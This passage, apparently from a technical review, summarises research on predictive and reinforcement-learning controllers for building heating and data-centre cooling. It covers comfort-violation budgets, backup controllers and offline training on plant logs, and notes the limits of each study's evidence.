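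| Heating | 12% | 0.040 °C |

Tightening the limit nearly eliminated violations and still saved 20 per cent, but the tests took place on different days, so the margin was not the only difference between them. The trains were parked and empty, so no passengers or opening doors disturbed the temperature. Aboudonia and colleagues compared their controller only with one that aims for the middle of the band. A simple rule that moved the target towards the edge of the band might have achieved part of the savings without any model.

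In *User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings*, Shi and Jones (2026) tested a linear model in an occupied Swiss house with a heat pump and underfloor heating. They refitted the model every hour to the latest five days of data and held out the preceding five days to set the margin. For each step of the eight-hour plan, the margin was the 98th percentile of the model's errors on the held-out data.

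Their controller then adjusts the limit according to the violations that actually occur. The resident chooses a budget α for the average violation per 15-minute step, measured in degrees times hours. After each step with violation v, the controller updates a balance:

new balance = old balance + 0.25(α − v).

A positive balance lets the controller reduce the margin and eventually exceed the limit by up to 0.5 °C. When the balance is zero or negative, the full margin applies.

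In three six-day runs, the budgets allowed the temperature to be 0.06, 0.12 and 0.20 °C below its lower limit on average. The actual averages were 0.058, 0.111 and 0.114 °C. The last run stayed well below its budget because the weather was so mild that the house hardly cooled even with the heating almost off. An MPC without a budget averaged 0.02 to 0.21 °C in two-day runs, depending on the penalty for violations. The heat pump's own controller averaged 0.008 °C. The runs took place between February and May, so Shi and Jones draw no conclusions about energy savings in the house.

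Their simulations of another house suggest that the type of model hardly matters with this kind of feedback. With a budget of 0.02, a linear model and a neural network both ended at 0.0198, and their energy use differed by less than 1 per cent. The controller corrects for a bad model by becoming more cautious after each violation. This works for comfort, where a warm hour tomorrow can make up for a cold one today, but not for a limit that must never be broken, because the controller corrects only after a violation.

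An earlier version of the idea controls how often violations happen instead of how severe they are. *Disturbance-Adaptive Data-Driven Predictive Control* (Shi, Salzmann and Jones, 2024) uses the update rule of adaptive conformal prediction from the section on held-out tests, but counts uncomfortable temperatures instead of prediction errors. In an occupied campus building, the controller kept violations to its target of 5 per cent of the time and used 20.5 per cent less energy than the default controller. It had 40 per cent fewer violations and used 5 per cent more energy than with a looser target.

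Shi and colleagues prove that the long-run share of violations stays within the target however inaccurate the model is. The proof relies on a backup controller, which takes over when violations have used up the allowance or the temperature leaves a wider range. It assumes that the backup, if run for long enough, keeps the share of violations within the target by itself. For buildings, they propose using the existing industrial controller as the backup. The guarantee therefore depends on that controller meeting this requirement, and the learned model mainly determines how much energy the building saves.

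### Data-centre cooling since 2018

Lazic and colleagues thought a mixture of linear models for different conditions would be the most promising improvement to their model. *Real-Time Control of Sustainable Data Centers* (2026) tests a similar idea in simulation, predicting a data centre's power consumption from its workload. A single linear formula had a mean absolute error of 6,050 watts. Using eight formulas, each for its own range of workloads, reduced the error to 425 watts, which allows the paper's tube controller to use narrower margins. The result concerns power rather than temperature, so it does not show how much a mixture would have helped on Google's server floor.

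Most research has instead moved to reinforcement learning with neural networks. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), DeepMind, Google and the equipment company Trane report savings of about 9 and 13 per cent at two commercial sites. They name learning from existing logs and satisfying constraints among the main difficulties. Meta's *Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes training a controller in an offline simulator, because one that learns on the real plant might overheat it.

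*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports the longest of these tests on a production data centre. The researchers trained a neural network on existing logs, without exploration on the plant. Because the data covered a narrow range, they built physical knowledge into the network, including the assumption that the same laws of physics hold when time runs backwards. The controller ran for 2,000 hours in total, saved 14 to 21 per cent of the cooling energy and broke no safety limit.

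This record is much longer than a few one-day runs, but it does not rule out occasional failures. If violations happened independently at an average rate of one every four weeks, a run of 2,000 hours would have none about one time in twenty. Training again treated the temperature limit as a penalty, not a hard constraint. Still, the result suggests that narrow logs can be useful if the model includes enough prior knowledge.

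Everyday practice has changed less than the research. Zhan and colleagues write that most data centres still use local, hand-tuned controllers that overcool to be safe, much like Google's in 2018. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, finds that algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from real deployments. It reports that learned controllers have deteriorated in real use as conditions changed, and that simplified assumptions about the load make simulated results look too good. In one of the studies it covers, correcting a learned controller's actions before they reached the plant reduced temperature violations far more than penalties during training did, as it did in the ball and spaceship simulations.

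More servers now also use liquid cooling, where the controller sets the temperature and flow of a coolant instead of fan speeds. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that most studies treat the data centre as a single thermal zone or work at the level of the whole building, and rarely model liquid-cooling loops in detail. *LC-Opt*, a simulation benchmark, models these loops from the cooling towers down to the valves for groups of servers. A linear model of air temperatures doesn't capture how coolant flow affects a chip, so operators who switch to liquid cooling need a new log in which the coolant settings vary enough to show their effects.
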